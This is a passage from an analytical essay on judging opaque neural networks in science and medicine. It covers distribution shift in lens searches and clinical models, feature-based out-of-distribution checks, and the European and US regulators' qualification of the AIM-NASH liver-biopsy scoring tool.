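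The most useful result concerned blur from the atmosphere and the telescope. Scores fell when images were blurrier than the training images, as expected, but also when they were sharper. The networks had trained on simulated lenses with a blur of about 1 arcsecond, while images in the real search had a blur of about 0.8 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the search may well have missed several lenses for this reason, and they recommend training on a wider range of blur.

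Noise made all of one network's predictions uncertain, while the other network predicted with high confidence that noisy images contained no lens. The second network produces fewer false alarms but misses more lenses, so astronomers estimating how many lenses exist need to know which network they are using.

A map like this is a partial domain of applicability for a network that remains opaque. Researchers have to think of each property beforehand, though, and the tests didn't examine combinations, such as faint galaxies in blurry images. The map also depends on the simulation, because most of the lenses were simulated. Researchers could get an error rate by counting correct answers in each group, but not from the average score, because network scores may be miscalibrated. With 200 images in a group and 90% correct, the error rate would be uncertain by about two percentage points.

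### Do simple models hold up better?

If simple models coped better with change, that would be a strong practical reason to replace a network. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are better in medicine, finance and policy, where relationships change over time, while complex models are better for stable problems such as protein folding. Lukas scored 15 fields on five signs of instability, including poor transfer between institutions and unreliable labels. In 13 fields, the score favored the type of model that performed better. Simple models performed better in eight of the ten fields rated unstable.

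However, "won" means different things in different fields. The winner was the model whose performance fell less in some fields, even if the other still performed better after the change, and the model with the higher score after the change in others. The table shows five of the ten unstable fields, with each model's AUC after the change or in its worst period.

| Prediction | Simple model | Complex model | Winner | Criterion |
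|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.716 | 0.740 | Simple | Smaller fall |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | Complex | Higher score |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.88 | Complex | Higher score |
| Loan default | 0.674 | 0.671 | Simple | Smaller fall |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 0.65 | Simple | Smaller fall |

The complex model scored about 0.02 higher in both intensive care and psychiatry, but it was counted as losing the first and winning the second. If the higher score decided all ten fields, the simple model would win six (one by only 0.003), lose three and tie one. That is too close to even to support a general rule. Some of the complex models were also not neural networks. The one for stock returns, for example, was a mathematical optimisation of the portfolio.

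Lukas ran the intensive-care comparison on 68,546 hospital stays. A logistic regression on nine features, such as age and heart rate, had an AUC of 0.733 in the training period and 0.716 and 0.739 in two later periods. A network using all the numerical data fell from 0.954 to 0.740 and 0.760. The 0.954 is a training score, so part of this fall is probably due to the network memorising patients rather than to a change in the hospital. To separate memorisation from hospital change, researchers would need the network's score on unseen patients from the first period.

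The right criterion depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a model should prefer the network here, because it ranked patients better in both later periods. A hospital trying to predict a model's future error has more reason to value stability, since the regression's early score predicted its later scores well. Lukas calls the comparison exploratory and acknowledges that it includes no formal assessment of bias in the studies it draws on.

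Simple models can also fail badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease, including a logistic regression, on patients from a different source. The conformal sets had a target coverage of 90%, but actual coverage fell from 97% on the original source to between 22% and 25% on the new one. The regression gave a single answer for every new patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. By contrast, the dark-matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted was more accurate on denser halos than the network it came from. The evidence so far supports testing each simple model on shifted data rather than assuming it will remain reliable.

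### What a short list of features makes checkable

Measured features let the hospital notice when a new patient is unlike those on whom it tested the model, but checking each feature's range separately is not enough. Suppose gap width and breathlessness have a correlation of 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average on both is fairly ordinary for someone with a severe case. A patient two above on one and two below on the other is very unusual, although each value alone looks the same as before. A standard distance that takes the correlation into account is

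$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two values in standard deviations from the average. It gives 2.1 for the first patient and 8.9 for the second. The hospital could send patients beyond a chosen distance to a doctor without showing a prediction.

Researchers can calculate similar distances from a network's activations or from raw pixels. But a doctor can't tell from a large distance between activations what is unusual about the patient, and the cause may be harmless, such as a new label on the image. If researchers calculate the distance from named features, the doctor can see which value is unusual and measure it again.

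This check can't detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome. If a new treatment shortens every recovery by a day, patients will have the same gaps and breathlessness scores as before, but every prediction will be a day too long. An unmeasured cause can have the same effect. The kidney study describes falling coverage as an immediate warning of such problems, but the hospital can calculate coverage only after it learns the true diagnoses. It must therefore follow up a random sample of patients for as long as it uses the model.

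A conformal interval around the whole network would require the same follow-up. If coverage fell, the hospital would know that something had changed but have few clues about the cause. With the two-feature model, it could find out which part had failed by remeasuring the gaps, comparing different doctors' breathlessness scores and refitting two coefficients. But until it has new outcomes, it still has to assume the old relationship holds.

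## What regulated uses require

In 2025 drug regulators in Europe and the United States endorsed an AI tool for clinical trials for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, uses neural networks to score liver biopsies. Both regulators relied mainly on tests of how well it performs and left a pathologist responsible for the result.

### How regulators qualify a biomarker

A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as blood sugar level, that indicates a disease or a response to treatment. A regulator that qualifies a biomarker accepts it for a stated purpose in any company's trials. According to PathAI (2025), the company that makes AIM-NASH, American drug developers can use the tool after qualification without resubmitting the evidence for it.

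The stated purpose, called the context of use, specifies who will use the biomarker, on which patients and for what decision. Developers also need evidence from analytical validation, which tests whether they can measure the biomarker accurately and repeatably, and from clinical validation, which tests whether it tracks the patient's condition or outcome. In a letter about another liver biomarker, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked the developer to describe what was still unknown and how it would fill the gaps.

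Biomarkers that don't involve AI go through the same programme. In its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the FDA qualified glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood, as a safety biomarker. Laboratories can measure this enzyme without a trained network, as Scorzato's remedy requires, but the FDA still took almost two years to review the evidence, from December 2023 to November 2025.

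### From pixels to a liver score

AIM-NASH is for trials of drugs against MASH, formerly called NASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score each biopsy from 0 to 3 for fat (steatosis), 0 to 3 for inflammation, 0 to 2 for swollen cells (ballooning) and 0 to 4 for scarring (fibrosis), where 4 means cirrhosis. The sum of the first three scores is the activity score. Trials usually admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and a certain amount of scarring, then count how many improve.

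The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes the tool in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). One group of networks labels every pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat or scar tissue. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second group, trained on scores from ten liver specialists, turns the resulting maps into the four scores. Some specialists score more strictly than others, so the training estimates each one's bias, and the finished tool leaves these biases out.

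This design resembles a concept bottleneck, but the pathologist accepts or rejects only the final scores. AIM-NASH reverses Scorzato's proposal because its network measures scores that people defined before the tool existed and can assign without it.

### Agreement with a panel of experts

No instrument reveals a biopsy's true scores, so PathAI used a panel as the reference. Two experts scored each biopsy and a third settled disagreements. At least three other pathologists also scored each biopsy on their own. PathAI measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa:

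$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,e_{ij}},$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of biopsies that received score $i$ from one reader and $j$ from the other, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. If two readers differ by 0.3 points on average, and would differ by 0.75 by chance, kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.75 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1.

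The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. The table shows each method's kappa with the panel.

| Score | Individual pathologists | AIM-NASH alone | Pathologist using AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

To pass, the tool had to have a kappa no more than 0.1 below that of the individual pathologists, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. It passed on all four scores and did clearly better than the pathologists on inflammation and ballooning.

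However, matching an individual pathologist is a lenient standard. The EMA points out that in a trial the tool and one pathologist will replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined the individual readings into a second panel and compared that with the first. The tool agreed with the first panel slightly less than the second panel did, but the difference was within the margin.

The panels are imperfect too. In an earlier study that the EMA cites, the kappa between two panels of three experts was only 0.46 for inflammation and 0.51 for ballooning. A low kappa for AIM-NASH may therefore reflect errors by the tool, the panel or both.

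The evidence is weakest for mild disease, because only 0.9% of the biopsies had no fibrosis and only 0.8% had no inflammation. The tool did not meet the margin for separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, with a difference of −0.042 and an interval whose lower end was −0.129. It also put more patients in stages 2 and 3 than individual pathologists did. It correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients in those stages than the pathologists, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. A trial for stages 2 and 3 that used the tool would therefore also admit more patients who don't belong in it.

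### Scanning the same slide again

PathAI advertises its algorithm as "100% repeatable". The algorithm gave identical scores when the company ran it five times on the same images, as any fixed program would.

A better test is to scan the slide again. PathAI did this with about 145 slides, first on three different days with one scanner, then at three sites with different operators and scanners of the same model. The table shows the percentage of scores that matched and how often two pathologists agreed.

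| Score | Same scanner, different days | Different sites | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93 | 86 | 70 |
| Inflammation | 96 | 85 | 45 |
| Ballooning | 96 | 91 | 56 |
| Fibrosis | 93 | 87 | 62 |

PathAI's target was to show agreement above 85%. The tool met this target for all four scores with one scanner, but only for ballooning across sites. The pathologists' figures aren't perfectly comparable with the tool's, because they compare scores from different people, while the tool's compare scores from one program. In published studies, a single pathologist who read the same slides twice gave matching scores 55% to 72% of the time, which is still well below the tool's agreement.

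The remaining disagreement would affect a trial. Suppose patients' livers don't change, but different sites scan their biopsies from before and after treatment. With 87% agreement, the fibrosis stage would appear to change in about 13% of them. If rises and falls are equally likely, 6% or 7% would count as improved. This would happen in the placebo group too, so it would make a drug's effect harder to detect but wouldn't create a false one. A second biopsy also samples a different piece of the liver, which adds variation that rescanning the same biopsy doesn't measure.

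Measurement stability requires a retrained version of the tool to give the same scores. The repeatability tests don't show whether it would, because they kept the tool's weights fixed. The regulators avoid this question by qualifying a single version.

### What the pathologist can change

Under the EMA's context of use, one pathologist checks the sample's quality, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each score. The FDA (2025) says pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". But in the procedure that PathAI proposed and the EMA found acceptable, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one point accepts its score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if they differ by two points or more.

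In the main study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the score, and by two points in less than 2%. Their review therefore changed few results and barely affected accuracy (see the first table). Pathologists who used the tool on the same slides agreed almost perfectly with one another, with kappas from 0.906 to 1. This consistency is useful in a trial, but it doesn't independently confirm the scores, because the pathologists had mostly accepted the same tool's output.

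Many trials count a drop of one fibrosis stage as success, so the one-point rule can let an error as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect pass the pathologist's review. The rule is reasonable because a single pathologist who differs by one point may well be the one who is wrong. But the review therefore protects mainly against gross failures, such as a badly stained slide. The EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs when people, rather than the tool, score the slides.

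The pathologist can also display the tool's maps as coloured overlays on the slide. To test them, PathAI showed three pathologists 160 small areas for each feature. The overlays had to mark the feature well enough in at least 85% of the areas that contained it, measured at the lower limit of the confidence interval. They failed for ballooning, where the rate was 87% but the lower limit was 83%. One pathologist had counted a type of cell as ballooned that the other two and the tool had not.

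The EMA concluded that this study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because pathologists also examine the slide themselves. Pathologists rated the overlays useful or very useful in only 35% to 44% of cases. The EMA thus considered both performance and a form of interpretability, but gave performance far more weight. The overlays show only what the first group of networks found, not how the second group turned it into a score.

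### Does the score track patients' health?

PathAI's "clinical validation" compared the tool with a panel of pathologists and didn't follow patients to see whose liver failed or who died. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* provides some evidence on outcomes, reporting that the tool's finer-grained scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis lived without their disease progressing.

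The four scores differ in how well they predict survival. In *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality* (Joszt and Younossi, 2026), the liver specialist Zobair Younossi says that fibrosis stage is the strongest independent predictor of death. Once doctors know the stage, the presence of MASH alone adds no information about mortality. AIM-NASH scored inflammation and ballooning, which help define MASH, more accurately than individual pathologists did, but it did not improve on their fibrosis scores. Its greater accuracy on inflammation and ballooning may therefore do little to help a trial predict who will live longer.

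PathAI also used the tool without a pathologist to rescore biopsies from five completed trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant only with the tool's scores. In a trial of resmetirom, the tool's scores showed the activity score falling by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% for the trial's main pathologist, so the gap between the groups shrank from 30 to 22 percentage points. Because such changes went in both directions across the trials, the EMA saw no sign of systematic bias. But rescoring can't show which set of scores was more accurate, even where it made a result significant.

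### The FDA's decision and its wider framework

In April 2020, PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to the FDA proposed the scores as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients fare. On 8 December 2025, the FDA qualified the tool as an aid to pathologists in MASH trials. The FDA's stated reason was that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

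According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the qualification covers admission to phase 2 and 3 trials and the assessment of results for accelerated approval. PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosis, so a hospital couldn't rely on the qualification to use it on ordinary patients. The EMA's opinion also does not affect the European Union's medical device rules or its AI Act, so a tool that qualifies for drug trials may still have to meet their separate requirements.

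The FDA has also proposed a general method for judging AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), it defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence. Developers would follow seven steps:

1. Define the question.
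2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Tests should be stricter and records more detailed when the risk is greater. The plan in step 4 has to describe the model, its data, its training and how the developers will evaluate it. Developers should also document the model's performance. The FDA doesn't endorse any particular AI technique, so they may use an opaque network if they provide enough evidence.

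The first three steps draw on an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers can't examine a network's equations the way they can a physics-based model's, so much more of the evidence for a network must come from tests.

The framework excludes drug discovery, in line with Duede's distinction between discovery and justification. It is also only advice, and at the end of June 2026 the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. The page also lists ten principles for good AI practice that the FDA and EMA published in January 2026, which developers "can consider".

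### One version, one scanner

The EMA's qualification covers only the locked version of AIM-NASH, used with the Aperio AT2 scanner. An identifier specifies that version's architecture and weights file. Scorzato counts such a file among a network's assumptions, and the EMA treats it similarly, because a major change to the tool may require a new qualification. But the EMA doesn't expect anyone to review the weights, and relies on tests of the tool's output.

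The regulator has no procedure for amending a qualification, so any company that uses the tool in a trial must report every change since the qualified version, however small, when it applies for approval of its drug.

A locked tool can also become less accurate as patients, scanners and laboratory methods change. The EMA calls this a significant scientific challenge that has no satisfactory solution so far. PathAI plans to keep collecting biopsies from trials, including extra cases of mild disease, and comparing the tool's scores with a panel's. A hospital would need similar follow-up for any model, but it is easier in a trial, where patients have biopsies anyway.

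### Is tested performance enough?

AIM-NASH is a good example for those who think reliable results are enough to justify using a tool. Pathologists have a term for ballooned cells but often disagree about which cells it applies to. If regulators had insisted on a tool whose every step people could follow, trials might have had to keep a less consistent method. Reliabilists would add that we also trust pathologists because of their results, even though we can't trace how they reach a score.

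A trial also limits the harm from scoring errors. The same tool scores both groups, so errors unrelated to the treatment tend to cancel out when researchers compare the groups. The regulators' decision seems reasonable for this narrow use, although a drug that changed how tissue takes up the stain could still cause errors in only one group.

The case for known features is stronger when conditions change. The EMA had to limit the tool to one scanner because PathAI had tested it on no other, and nobody can tell from the weights whether another scanner would be safe. If a model instead used the percentage of a slide's area covered by scar tissue, a laboratory could scan a slide on which people had measured that area, see how far off the new scanner's reading was, and add this error to the model's error budget. A partial replacement like AsymMirai wouldn't allow this, because its image layers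 are still a neural network.

Known features also help people find faults. In PathAI's tests, fibrosis scores were less reproducible on slides from one trial, and the company blamed faded stains. If staff routinely measured stain strength, they could check that explanation and reject faded slides before scoring. PathAI could explain the failed overlay test because the disagreement was about particular cells that people could look at.

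Features that people can measure don't guarantee acceptance, though. Doctors already use a simple formula called FIB-4 to estimate the risk of liver fibrosis:

$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}},$$

where AST and ALT are the levels of two liver enzymes in the blood, in units per litre, and platelets are counted in billions per litre. A 60-year-old with an AST of 45, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 150 scores 3.0. If the laboratory had reported half the true platelet count, the correct score would be 1.5, and repeating the count would reveal the mistake.

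Even so, in a November 2026 interview, the liver specialist Rohit Loomba was still discussing what it could take for regulators to accept noninvasive tests in place of biopsies in drug trials (*MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition*, Loomba, 2026). Health insurers already use such tests to approve and monitor treatment, according to Joszt and Younossi. Named measurements also need common standards. Loomba notes that laboratories use different cutoffs for ALT, which can cause doctors to overlook abnormal results.

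A company that replaced AIM-NASH with a short formula would therefore still have to compare it with a panel, repeat the measurements at several sites and show that its scores track patients' health. The formula would save work later, when a laboratory bought a new scanner or the scores began to drift, because staff could check each measurement separately. These checks would be most valuable in hospitals that use a model in place of a pathologist, since they would have no routine expert readings to reveal a fault.
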